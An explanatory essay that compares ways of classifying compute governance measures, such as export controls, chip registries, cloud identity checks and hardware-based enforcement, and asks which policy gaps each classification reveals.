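# Ways of classifying compute governance measures, and which gaps each reveals

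## What is a compute measure, and what should a classification of them do?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Governments began acting on it in earnest in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have proposed many more measures than governments have adopted. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe compute governance as using compute to pursue AI policy goals, such as limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry or competing with other states.

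A compute measure is a law, programme or technical proposal that acts on compute in order to influence AI or who has it. The term covers both a ban on selling chips to China and a grant of free supercomputer time to a university laboratory, which have little in common except the hardware. Several authors have therefore sorted compute measures into categories. An empty category sometimes marks work that someone still has to do, but assuming that it does is sometimes badly wrong.

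### Compute and how to count it

The hardware at issue is mostly AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end data center chips built for AI work, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. These chips come from a long international supply chain. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the typical case, in which Nvidia designs a chip, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes it, and Microsoft or Amazon houses it in a data center.

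Developers use the chips for training and inference. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and inference means running the trained model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, but inference can also use a lot of compute, because many copies of the finished model can run at once and extra compute during inference helps a model with hard problems in mathematics and programming. The two also look different from outside. According to Heim and colleagues, a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

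The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A number of FLOP is an amount of work. Operations per second are a speed, and rules have used both. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. For clusters of linked chips, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts, it set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, combined with a minimum networking speed. Dividing one by the other shows how they relate:

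10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A cluster at the second threshold could therefore finish a run at the first threshold in under two weeks if it ran at full speed throughout, which real clusters do not.

Numbers like these are compute thresholds, stated amounts of compute above which a rule applies. They suit lawmakers because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. They also become outdated as training compute grows, unless lawmakers amend them. By Heim and colleagues' figures, the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months.

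Data and algorithms matter too, but Sastry and colleagues argue for acting on hardware because chips are harder to copy than files. Large clusters draw enough power to be detectable, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and chips and their operations can be counted. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

### Ten measures and their status in late 2026

The ten measures below differ in sponsor, purpose and maturity, and make a fixed set on which to try out each classification.

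1. *Export controls on chipmaking equipment.* These keep a country from buying the machines it would need to make advanced chips itself. The Biden administration introduced them, and they extend to the most advanced machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints circuit patterns on silicon. In early December 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies align their own controls; the Dutch government objected to its reach over ASML's sales to China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported.

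2. *Export controls on AI chips.* The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and requires licences for many other exports. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries for which exporters need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, it also requires a licence for chips going to any data center in the world that the exporter knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The cut-off corresponds to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

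3. *Subsidies for chip factories.* Public money lowers the cost of making chips at home. The United States and the European Union were each investing about $50 billion through their Chips Acts, by Heim and colleagues' figures of March 2024.

4. *An international chip registry.* This would be a shared record of which AI chips exist and who holds them. Sastry and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still described international compute proposals in general as conceptual or in early negotiation. The nearest thing in Congress is national: the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

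5. *Limits on building data centers.* On July 14, 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a statewide moratorium in New York, for up to a year, on new data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more. It spares projects whose applications for certain state permits were already complete, as Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, explains. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found.

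6. *Customer identity checks by cloud providers.* A provider must establish who is renting its chips, much as a bank must know its depositors; the usual name is know-your-customer, or KYC. Executive Order 14110 provided for such checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The rule of November 2026 has a narrower version: overseas data centers that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

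7. *Reporting of large clusters and training runs to government.* Executive Order 14110 created the American version, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. In the European Union, Article 52 of the AI Act obliges a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes the Act's compute threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. American export rules contain reporting duties of another kind, on chips sent abroad. Data centers with advance approval to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note. Such reports show where chips are and leave open what anyone trains on them.

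8. *Public computing for researchers.* Governments give time on large machines to people who could not afford it. Europe's EuroHPC programme has about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027 and charges researchers nothing. The American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, supplied about as much compute as 5,000 H100 chips in August 2025, by Nagar and Eaves's estimate. All of it together, at full speed, would need about a month for one training run of 10^25 FLOP.

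9. *Hardware limits on linking chips.* Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very fast. Sastry and colleagues suggest chips built to form fast links with only a small number of others, which would serve for small jobs and be of little use for large ones. No such chip existed in March 2024, and Ansari's survey of April 2026 lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

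10. *Prosecution of chip smugglers.* In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server builder, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The Justice Department is also leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.

The registry and the linking limits are only proposals, which is easy to forget when a table lists them beside laws in force. Ansari similarly complains that the literature on hardware mechanisms tends to describe every proposal at the same level of abstraction, whether or not anyone could build it.

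### Two cases at the edge of the definition

A compute measure must act on compute, and it must do so in order to influence AI or who has it. New York's moratorium meets the first condition, but its stated purpose is to give the state time to work out how to assess the electricity and water demands of very large data centers and their effects on nearby communities. On a strict reading, that makes it environmental policy. It is still included among the ten because it affects the supply of compute in the same way as a limit meant to influence AI would, whatever the governor's reasons.

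The European Union's threshold raises the opposite problem. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues estimated that the threshold covered three or four existing systems, including GPT-4.

Heim and colleagues present the threshold as an example of compute governance, which fits their broad definition. The argument for excluding it is that compute only determines which models the Act's risk duties apply to. The duties don't change anyone's access to chips, and a risk assessment would look the same if the law had selected models by their number of users or their test scores. Similarly, a law that makes companies with more than 250 employees publish their pay gaps is hardly a limit on hiring. An author who requires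 a compute measure to supply, restrict or observe hardware or its use would therefore exclude the Act's risk duties.

The narrower reading seems better here. A developer may keep a training run just under 10^25 FLOP to escape the duties, but this effect on compute is a side effect of the threshold, and lawmakers would probably regard it as evasion. The one exception is the notice that a developer owes the Commission under Article 52, which is a report on a training run and belongs with measure 7. The same statute thus contains both compute measures and other duties, which is a good reason to classify individual duties instead of whole laws.

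### Three forms of classification

The simplest classification is a list of categories. Sastry and colleagues sort twelve illustrative mechanisms under visibility, allocation and enforcement, the three capacities they think compute can strengthen. Avellar and Grunewald sort ten ways of checking on exported chips by whether each verifies a chip's location, user or use.

A grid crosses two lists, so that each measure has a place on both. Ansari's survey can be read as a grid. It sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and rates the feasibility of each on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, which makes twelve combinations. A cloud provider's billing records fall under monitoring and currently deployable. An on-chip counter that would tally operations also falls under monitoring, but is rated as still requiring research and development.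 A list by function alone would not show that the records exist and the counter does not. A cell is any single category in a list or any combination in a grid.

The third form starts from a goal, rather than from existing measures, and breaks it down into the tasks that someone must perform to reach it. For example, the goal might be to keep leading AI compute away from a particular country's companies. According to Ansari, American chip export controls can work only if someone can verify after the sale who is using a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from getting equivalent compute by renting it from a cloud provider or combining many weaker chips. An analyst can rewrite each condition as a task and then look for a measure that performs it. In April 2026, Ansari concluded that the controls themselves provided none of these abilities.

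The breakdown has the drawback that, unlike the other two forms, it requires somebody to state the goal, and people who disagree about the goal will draw up different tasks. Subsidies for chip factories don't fit anywhere in the breakdown above, but a government worried about its dependence on foreign factories might put them first.

### What makes a classification a good one

Information systems researchers have worked out fairly formal requirements for taxonomies. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013), by Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann, defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic on every dimension. The categories on each dimension therefore must not overlap, and together they must cover everything in the taxonomy's scope.

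Compute measures make the first test hard to meet. Suppose a cloud provider checks a customer's identity, finds a front company and refuses the sale. The check has both produced information and blocked a sale. Ansari files identity checks under monitoring and says the headings reflect each mechanism's *primary* function. This is a sensible way to settle such cases, but it is also a concession that the functions overlap.

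A classification passes the coverage test if every measure fits into one of its categories. It can pass even when some problems have no measure to address them, because the test only considers measures people have already thought of.

A further test is whether different people, working separately, put the same measure in the same place. It comes from the study of coding and rating more than from Nickerson and his colleagues. The common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

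κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. For example, two readers might sort the ten measures under three headings, each putting three measures under the first, five under the second and two under the third. Chance agreement is then 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38. If the readers agree on eight measures, kappa is 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68. If they agree on seven, it is about 0.52. Because one disagreement changes kappa this much in such a small set, it is more useful to know which measures the readers disagreed on, and why, than to know the score.

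One of Nickerson and his colleagues' conditions for finishing a classification is that every characteristic has at least one object under it, so empty categories must be removed. This is reasonable when describing a collection of existing things, but when looking for absent policies, an empty category may be the one that shows what is missing. A classification meant to expose gaps therefore has to get at least some of its categories from somewhere other than the measures already under discussion.

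### What counts as a gap

A gap is an actor, stage, moment or stock of compute that no measure covers but that must be covered to meet a stated goal. The same omission can therefore be a gap under one goal but not under another.

Most large grids have empty cells simply because they have more cells than measures. Ansari also maps the mechanisms onto four settings in which governments or companies might use them, such as domestic regulation or a multilateral treaty. Crossing function, feasibility and setting would give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 cells. If each of the 20 mechanisms had one place, at least 28 cells would be empty, but this would not show that 28 policies are missing.

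An empty cell can be harmless in substance. In a grid that crosses the size of the hardware with the function of the measure, the cell for enforcement on home computers would be empty. If the goal is to oversee the training of the largest models, nothing is missing, because nobody trains them on home computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend keeping small-scale computing out of compute governance, partly to protect privacy. If the goal is to prevent every dangerous model, the empty cell could matter. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. A harmful model of that size would fall below any threshold aimed at the leading systems. Even then, it may be better to leave the cell empty, since measures strict enough to catch such a model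 would also burden many harmless ones.

The reverse error is to take a full cell for a solved problem. A cell for restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips has had an entry since October 2022, when the export controls began. Yet Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in data centers in Southeast Asia. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress in 2025 that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and his bill to extend them passed the House. If the goal was to keep chips off Chinese soil, renting was no gap. If it was to keep Chinese developers from training models on them, it was a large one, and it stood open until the rule of November 2026 began to close it. (The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.)

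Smuggling is a different kind of failure. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The law already forbids this and prosecutors already pursue it, so a measure covers the conduct but fails to stop all of it. It seems better to call that weak coverage and to keep the word "gap" for what no measure reaches, because a gap needs a new rule, while weak coverage needs more inspectors or better tools. A plain list cannot separate the two, since it records only that a measure exists. Avellar and Grunewald also rate each of their mechanisms for effectiveness. On-site inspection gets their highest rating, but the alleged Super Micro smugglers set out to fool an inspection with non-working replica servers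 carrying copied labels and serial-number stickers.

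## What do visibility, allocation and enforcement cover, and where did they come from?

The headings visibility, allocation and enforcement come from the February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. The paper mainly argues that compute is a good target for government action, and it uses the headings to organise examples of what governments might do. The researchers disagree about which of those examples, if any, would be desirable.

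### From four properties to three capacities

The argument starts from four properties of compute. One is that compute is *detectable*, because large clusters are hard to hide. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. But most large data centers house general-purpose hardware, so a satellite image may not show whether anyone is using them for AI.

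Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Published algorithms lack this property, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

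A *concentrated supply chain* is a property of the industry, and in the argument it strengthens the other three properties. In 2020 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML makes. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Policy can reduce this concentration, since a country that cannot buy chips has a reason to build its own supply chain.

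Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or talent. These ratings are judgements, but the contrast is large enough that changing one or two of them would not change the conclusion.

The paper links the four properties to the three capacities fairly loosely. Its summary diagram groups the properties together and the capacities together, without matching one to another. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, connects detectability with visibility, and excludability and quantifiability with allocation, but names no property for enforcement. Detectability and excludability would fit, because catching a rule-breaker requires detection and cutting one off requires exclusion. But enforcement would then rest on the same properties as the other two capacities. The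 four properties explain why governments can act on compute, but they don't imply that there should be three capacities instead of two or five, so that choice must have another basis.

### The twelve mechanisms

Sastry and colleagues list four mechanisms under each capacity:

| Capacity | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimating actors' AI capabilities from public information about compute; required reporting of training compute by cloud providers and developers; an international chip registry; workload monitoring that preserves privacy |
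| Allocation | Advancing beneficial AI ahead of other AI; redistributing AI development and deployment across and within countries; changing the overall pace of AI progress; a joint international megaproject |
| Enforcement | Physical limits on linking chips; remote enforcement through the hardware; control of risky training runs by several parties; conditions on access that cloud providers apply digitally |

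*Visibility* is the ability to understand "how actors use, develop, and deploy AI", and which actors matter most at the frontier. Under a chip registry, producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, which auditors could check for missing chips. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, though in 2024 it was still unclear how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. The proposal relies heavily on the concentrated supply chain, which would make it extremely hard to build a secret factory for unregistered chips. A complete registry would show how much compute each owner has but not what they do with it, which workload monitoring would address.

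*Allocation* means influencing the direction of AI development by changing how AI capabilities are distributed among actors and projects. Between countries, "negative redistribution" makes it harder for particular countries to get compute, as American export controls do, while "positive redistribution" gives compute to countries that lack it. The authors think reserving chips for poorer countries would probably achieve little at first, because data centers also need electricity, water and specialists. Reserving part of the world's existing capacity for those countries at subsidised prices would be quicker. The two kinds of redistribution can also conflict, because a government that sends chips only to states able to prevent misuse will mostly refuse poor ones.

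*Enforcement* concerns violations of rules. One example is remote enforcement, in which a small processor on the chip would hold a cryptographically signed licence that a regulator would renew from time to time. If the licence expired or was illegitimate, the chip would slow down or stop working. This could make export controls more selective, since a government could allow chips to be exported but restrict how they are used abroad. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" calls such mechanisms highly speculative and warns that an attacker who gained control of them could disable computing infrastructure.

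The three lists contain somewhat different kinds of things. A government could build a registry or a chip with a licence on it, but changing the pace of AI progress is a result it might pursue through a production quota, a compute reserve or a subsidy. The three headings may therefore differ in how many policies they offer, even though each lists four mechanisms.

The enforcement list also leaves out ordinary legal enforcement, such as civil and criminal penalties, although Sastry and colleagues say technical mechanisms would need it alongside them. Prosecuting chip smugglers, for example, fits their definition of enforcement but resembles none of their four examples.

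### Trial and error, Ostrom and differential development

In footnote 57, the authors write that they know of no standard taxonomy and reached their headings "via trial and error in organizing several compute-related policy mechanisms". In other words, they had the mechanisms first and looked for headings to put them under. They credit two influences.

Visibility and enforcement draw partly on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied how people who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system avoid ruining it, and found that many groups manage this without a private owner or a central authority. The arrangements that lasted had features in common, including monitoring of the resource and its users, and sanctions that start mild and grow with repeated offences.

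Ostrom's work on commons only partly fits compute, and Sastry and colleagues take two functions from it but leave out most of the institutions. Her work deals with resources from which it is hard to exclude people, whereas they argue that excluding people from compute is easy and describe compute as having the key attributes of a private good. In many of Ostrom's cases the monitors were also the users, or answered to them, while a chip registry would mainly inform governments.

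Allocation became prominent because of differential technological development, an idea Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors set out in 2022. The idea is that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, so governments and funders should speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. They can favour safety technologies, defences, or less risky substitutes. For compute, this could mean subsidising inference for people defending computer networks.

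Sastry and colleagues argue that, as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities will become possible on computers too small and too common to regulate. In the meantime, large, regulated clusters could be used to prepare defences. A classification limited to monitoring and sanctions would have no obvious place for this, or for giving a university a supercomputer.

Lennart Heim, one of the paper's primary authors, had been using three different categories. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (April 2023) has successive chapters on monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. Heim's reading list *Transformative AI and Compute*, last updated in November 2023 apart from minor changes, similarly divides compute governance into monitoring, restricting and promoting access. The newer scheme seems likely to have grown out of this one, given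 the shared author. If so, monitoring became visibility, restricting and promoting merged into allocation, and enforcement was new.

Adding enforcement made room for measures such as prosecuting smugglers, which is not really monitoring, restricting or promoting access. But allocation now includes both an export ban, which restricts access to compute, and a free supercomputer, which expands it. The allocation heading would therefore look as full for a government that only restricted access as for one that also provided it. Heim's older division is better for finding this gap because it separates restricting access from promoting it.

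### Where allocation and enforcement overlap

Footnote 57 also notes that the categories overlap, giving the example of withholding compute from an actor that violates norms. A cloud provider might refuse one developer because it skipped a required safety audit, and another because its headquarters are in a restricted country. Both developers lose access to the same chips, so someone who knows about a refusal but not the reason for it cannot tell which category it belongs to.

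The paper offers a basis for distinguishing allocation from enforcement. It describes allocation as depending on reliable advance information about which actors are likely to be beneficial or harmful, and enforcement as suited to messier cases in which the same user does some of both. By this distinction, the refusal over the audit is enforcement because it responds to something the developer did, and the refusal over the headquarters is allocation because it rests on a prediction.

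Export controls don't fit neatly into one category. Sastry and colleagues treat them as negative redistribution, a form of allocation. But in their chapter on enforcement, they say that regulators can cut an actor's flow of compute because it is likely to break rules or as a penalty for past violations, and in a footnote they call export controls "arguably (at least partially)" an example. Export controls are also rules themselves, which smugglers break and licences on chips might one day enforce, and the scheme has no category for making rules.

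The shorter summary shows the overlap more clearly. According to Heim and colleagues, governments can "limit access" to compute to shape its allocation, and can monitor activity, limit access or build guardrails into hardware to enforce rules. Of these three enforcement activities, only the guardrails do not also appear under visibility or allocation.

### Two definitions of enforcement

Sastry and colleagues first define enforcement, one of their three capacities, as the ability to "respond to violations of norms or laws related to AI". Their chapter on enforcement defines it as the capacity to "prevent or respond to violations of rules", so it also includes measures that stop violations before they happen.

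If the definition of enforcement said only "respond", it would exclude some of the paper's own examples. There is no violation to respond to when a chip cannot form fast links with thousands of others, or when a training run cannot start until several parties have signed for it. Remote licences would count only when a regulator revoked one after a breach. A cloud provider's digital controls would count when the provider cut off a customer who had broken a condition, but not when it demanded audit results before granting access.

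With "prevent" included, all four examples fit, but so do many other measures. Export controls prevent violations by keeping chips from likely violators. An identity check prevents a banned customer from renting. Even a registry may prevent some diversion, because resellers know that an auditor could trace the chips. Only measures that give somebody compute would still clearly count as allocation.

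One possible fix is to count prevention as enforcement only where a rule exists apart from the measure. A device that stops a lorry from exceeding 90 kilometres an hour enforces a speed limit only if there is one. Likewise, limits on linking chips would enforce a legal cap on the size of training runs only in a country that had such a cap. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report very large runs but did not forbid them. Heim and colleagues give the example of limiting links between chips exported to China, to hamper Chinese developers of frontier models. That looks more like allocation, carried out through the design of the chip. Measure 9 would then fall under different headings depending on the surrounding law, which is awkward in a classification but describes the measure fairly.

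### Purposes, capacities or steps

Some of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about what kind of thing visibility, allocation and enforcement are. Sastry and colleagues call them capacities and compare them with state capacity, roughly a government's ability to carry out its policies. Heim and colleagues describe them as both "ways" of using compute to govern AI and kinds of governance "goals".

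Visibility, allocation and enforcement make poor goals. Governments seldom want visibility for its own sake, and the full paper treats public safety and equitable access as objectives that the three capacities help to achieve. Visibility and enforcement can be read as steps, since a regulator has to notice a violation before punishing it. Allocation doesn't fit into that sequence, because a ministry can give a laboratory time on a supercomputer without having detected anything or planning to punish anyone.

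The best of the three readings treats visibility, allocation and enforcement as capacities. On this reading the overlaps are mostly harmless, because one measure can add to several capacities at once. It also means that the scheme is not a strict classification with one place for each measure. It works better as a set of questions to ask about a stated goal: whether a government can see what it needs to see, move compute where it needs to go, and deal with people who break the rules.

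Several purposes, such as supporting domestic industry, don't clearly fit under any of the headings, although Heim and colleagues name that one among the main aims of compute governance. The full paper discusses chip factory subsidies as a way to change how compute is distributed between countries, and later as something that has probably sped up AI. Both effects belong with allocation, but they don't cover the motives of a government that wants factory jobs or a secure supply of chips for its car makers.

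Revenue is similar. A tax on chip sales would raise prices and so have some effect on who buys, but classifying it as allocation would describe it by a side effect. Energy and land use are only partly covered. The paper points out that reports on compute use could help assess its environmental impact, so that information falls under visibility. New York's moratorium on large data centers goes beyond reporting and stops construction. It redistributes AI capabilities only incidentally, and the rule it imposes isn't about AI.

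These omissions follow from the definitions, which all refer to AI. That scope is reasonable for a paper about governing AI, but it means that a government with an industrial or environmental goal cannot use the three headings to find out what it has missed.

### What the scheme was for

Much of this criticism holds the authors to a standard they did not set for themselves. They call their mechanisms illustrative and their discussion of them brief and exploratory. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary, *What role can compute play in AI governance*, that the authors do not presume the report to be the "final word". Heim and colleagues ask readers to take little for granted and to offer alternative ideas.

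The scheme explains well what compute is good for. Sastry and colleagues describe four things governments were already doing in early 2024: investing in domestic compute, subsidising access to it, controlling exports, and requiring reports above compute thresholds. The first three are mainly allocation, while reporting adds visibility. None is enforcement built into hardware. A policymaker who thought compute governance was about who gets chips could learn from this that hardware might also be used for visibility and enforcement.

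That finding concerns policy missing from a whole heading, and the scheme is much less help within a heading. Its categories came from sorting mechanisms already in hand, so below the three main headings it has no empty categories that would reveal a missing mechanism. Each heading has four mechanisms because of how the paper is laid out, so the even split doesn't show where proposals are scarce.

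### How later work has changed it

Later authors have mostly replaced the headings or questioned their assumptions, without arguing against the scheme directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a compute threshold, under the headings governance, enforcement and verification. Governance here means setting the rules, which had no heading of its own in the 2024 scheme.

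They also settle the ambiguity between preventing and responding to violations by dividing enforcement into proactive and reactive parts, and they use taxes to explain the difference. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, while the authorities collect back taxes after discovering an underpayment. Similarly, a licence on a chip blocks a forbidden run beforehand, while a regulator seizes illicit chips or fines a data center afterwards.

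In their account, verification is the audit that follows, and its results feed back into the rules, so this time the headings are steps in a cycle. Al Ramiah and colleagues apply the three headings to three "intervention points" (technical restrictions in hardware, traceability of chips and users, and regulation of production and trade), which makes a grid of nine cells.

Al Ramiah and colleagues don't use allocation as a heading. Their purpose is to stop certain training runs, so they have little reason to ask who should receive more compute, and their framework has no place for public computing for researchers. Ansari's headings for hardware mechanisms also leave out allocation. Sastry and colleagues discuss customer identity checks under visibility, while Al Ramiah and colleagues list them as both a traceability tool and proactive enforcement. The two groups appear to agree on what an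 identity check does, but they classify it by different effects.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses more of Ostrom's original principles than the 2024 paper did. It sets them against layers of AI, including compute, in a grid, and the column with the least in it is graduated sanctions. Its first research priority is therefore to design enforcement that is graduated instead of all-or-nothing. The 2024 paper drew on Ostrom but didn't take up this principle, and most of the mechanisms it lists either permit something or block it. The chip that slows down when its licence lapses is a partial exception.

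The same work calls the combination of compute and collective choice its most contested cell. Public programmes pool computing power, but administrators decide who may use it. An elected allocation board or a council of user institutions could decide instead. This is a fair criticism of the allocation heading, which doesn't distinguish public computing programmes by who makes these decisions. It applies less to export controls, because governments are unlikely to give the excluded companies a vote.

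Work on inference questions the four properties themselves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats them as the reason why training compute has been a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and then argues that any such measure should include inference. It suggests a weighted sum of logarithms, which with weights *a* and *b* would be:

capability ≈ *a* · log(training compute) + *b* · log(inference compute)

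If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference with ten times the inference compute. This weakens quantifiability, because a developer can total the training compute once a run ends, but inference compute depends on how each user runs the model and can differ from one question to the next.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference might make a model trained below a compute threshold as powerful as one trained above it. As of March 2025, many techniques for using more inference had a limit beyond which they didn't help, though developers were quickly raising that limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute governance instruments were designed for training and typically make no assumptions about inference.

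Sastry and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that most AI compute already went to inference, but their definition of visibility covers deployment only "to a lesser extent", because one user can run a model on far less hardware than training requires. A registry would count inference chips too, and workload monitoring might distinguish inference from training. But the reporting duty they list is for training compute, and they don't subdivide visibility by how chips are used, so it is easy to miss that inference has no matching duty.

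## What changes when the headings are monitoring, verification and enforcement?

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, published a hardware survey in April 2026 and a companion to it, *Beyond Training*, in September. The companion covers mechanisms that act while a finished model is running. It keeps the survey's three headings, readiness scale and count of twenty mechanisms, and again judges how well the mechanisms suit four governance settings. Compared with the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, these headings split visibility into monitoring and verification, and leave out allocation.

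### Observing and proving

In the April taxonomy, monitoring means detecting what people use compute for. Verification means proving that their claims of compliance are true, and enforcement means constraining or penalising those who don't comply.

A cloud provider's billing records are a monitoring mechanism. They show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Suppose a customer rented 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second:

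1,000 chips × 2.6 million seconds × 10^15 operations per second = 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

The customer cannot have used these chips to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. But the records leave out any chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere, and they don't show what the customer computed.

Proof of training is a verification mechanism. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and logs which data it used between saves. A verifier can then rerun a segment of training from one saved copy and check that it leads to the next. In a version that Ansari takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware on the chip would save the copies and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and inspectors would examine the logs of a sample of chips. To protect trade secrets, both sides would run the check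 on a cluster they both trust. Shavit leaves the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work.

Not all authors draw the line between monitoring and verification where Ansari does. The vocabulary comes from arms control, where the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines verification as the process of assessing whether another country is complying with an agreement. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites an expert panel that counted the collection of information as part of verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise count customer identity checks, one of Ansari's monitoring mechanisms, as part of verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates monitoring from verification much as Ansari does. It describes its record of a cluster's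 traffic as raw evidence needed to verify correctness and compliance later.

Separating monitoring from verification is useful, even if the split is partly a convention, because it shows that governments have asked for information without acquiring the means to check it. According to Ansari, compute rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Under a single visibility heading, a reporting duty would be enough to make the category look covered.

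### Mechanisms that nobody can build yet

The readiness scale adapts engineers' technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. A mechanism is *currently deployable* (levels 7 to 9) if working prototypes or production systems exist, and *near-term* (4 to 6) if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It *requires R&D* (2 to 3) if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is *speculative* (1) if it is a concept without a clear route to implementation. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

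| Taxonomy and function | Mechanisms | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: monitoring | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardware: verification | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hardware: enforcement | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Inference: monitoring | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inference: verification | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Inference: enforcement | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

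The hardware ratings add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear twice, in versions of different maturity. For example, limits on linking chips are rated near-term when data center infrastructure caps the cluster size, and speculative when the chip itself enforces the limit.

The hardware list divides almost evenly by function, with seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. However, only one of the six verification mechanisms, physical inspection, is rated deployable, and it needs no new technology. Another verification mechanism is the trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that can attest which code it is running. Nvidia's H100 has one, but as of April 2026 it did not support jobs spread over several chips, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. Checking only whether verification has any proposals would miss this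 gap.

A mechanism can also need only a small share of a chip's transistors and still be far from ready. One design for metering compute on the chip uses 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Yet nobody has a functional prototype, according to Ansari.

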